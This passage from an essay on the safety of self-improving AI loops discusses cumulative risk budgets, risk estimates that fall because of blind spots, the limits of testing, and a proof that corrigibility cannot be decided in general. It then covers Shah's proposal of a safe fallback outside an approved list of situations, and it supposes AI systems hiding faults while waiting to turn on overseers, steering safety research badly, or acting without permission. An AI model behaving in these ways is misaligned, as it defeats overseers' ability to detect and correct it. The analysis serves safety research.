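Another approach limits the total risk over a system's lifetime. *SGM* (2025) describes a machine that changes itself only when statistical evidence supports the change, and each change uses up part of a fixed allowance for error. The guarantee covers changes that fail to improve a chosen measure, but it does not limit catastrophic losses. Restarting the system can remove drift, but it does not reset the allowance, because the risk from earlier runs still counts towards the total. If a developer restarted a loop 50 times and each run carried an independent 2% risk, the total risk would be about 64%.

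### Why the system's own estimates are not enough

In practice, earlier systems would have to estimate the risk of later ones, because people could not examine every candidate. A falling estimate would not by itself show that the risk is falling. Suppose the true risk stays at 1%, but each new system recognises only half as many kinds of catastrophe as its predecessor. The reported risk would be 1%, then 0.5%, then 0.25%, as if the loop were becoming safer. Copies of the same system with the same blind spot would agree on these figures.

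Testing can expose some of these mistakes, but it soon requires an impractical number of trials. In the tenth round of the halving series, the risk should be about one in 51,200. To be 95% confident that it is no higher, developers would need about 150,000 independent trials without a catastrophe. The trials would have to resemble real use and still be safe if the system failed, which is the difficulty Gillen describes.

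Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one can build an agent that misbehaves if and only if that program eventually stops. Deciding whether every such agent will misbehave would therefore require a general method for telling which programs stop, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that none exists. Checking an agent over a fixed number of steps is feasible, but the agent may still misbehave later. A developer could also use only agents simple enough to analyse.

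The system therefore needs outside evidence at some point. Developers could plant known faults to test whether it still detects dangers that its predecessors detected. Human experts could investigate a random sample of its risk estimates without its help. These checks could reveal that its estimates are getting worse, but they would cover only the dangers that people had thought to include.

### A fallback outside approved situations

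In the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Rohin Shah wrote that any safety argument for a loop needs some property that survives every round of learning and self-modification. Human values are a poor choice because they are complicated and people themselves get them wrong. Corrigibility is a candidate, but if it proves too hard, Shah suggested a less ambitious property, which is that the system returns to a safe baseline whenever it is outside a list of acceptable situations. The list can grow over time.

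A transit planning system might at first be allowed only to estimate construction costs and delays on existing bus routes. If it were asked about a new kind of rail system, or asked to edit its own training data, it would stop and refer the request to the people it works with. After studying how it handled rail questions in trials, they could allow it to answer those too.

Such a system is attractive because people can notice when it fails. If the list is too short, the system cannot finish its task, and people can then decide whether to extend the list. Shah thinks a method does not have to work at every level of capability, as long as people can see when it stops working, fix it and continue, and that a system well beyond human ability could help design the next method. Shah adds that the system must not be waiting for a chance to turn against its overseers, since in that case its faults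 would not show in time.

Demski was less comfortable with this. A system only slightly smarter than any human, with somewhat wrong values, could still change what people want over the long run or steer safety research in a bad direction. It might also be more capable than its developers thought. Demski objected in particular to arguments that end in "it's probably fine", and wanted an estimate of the probability each time, because a chain of such judgements cannot justify high confidence.

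Risks also add up as the list grows. Each new entry might be a mistake, so 100 entries with a 1% risk each are no safer than 100 rounds of a loop with the same risk. The difference is that people decide when to add an entry, and they can stop while the system is still useful. The system must also recognise when a situation is not on the list. If it meets 200 unfamiliar situations in a year and mistakes 1% of them for approved ones, it will act without permission about twice. Developers also need a safe baseline. A planning system can stop and wait, but a system that controls trains cannot safely stop one halfway through a junction.
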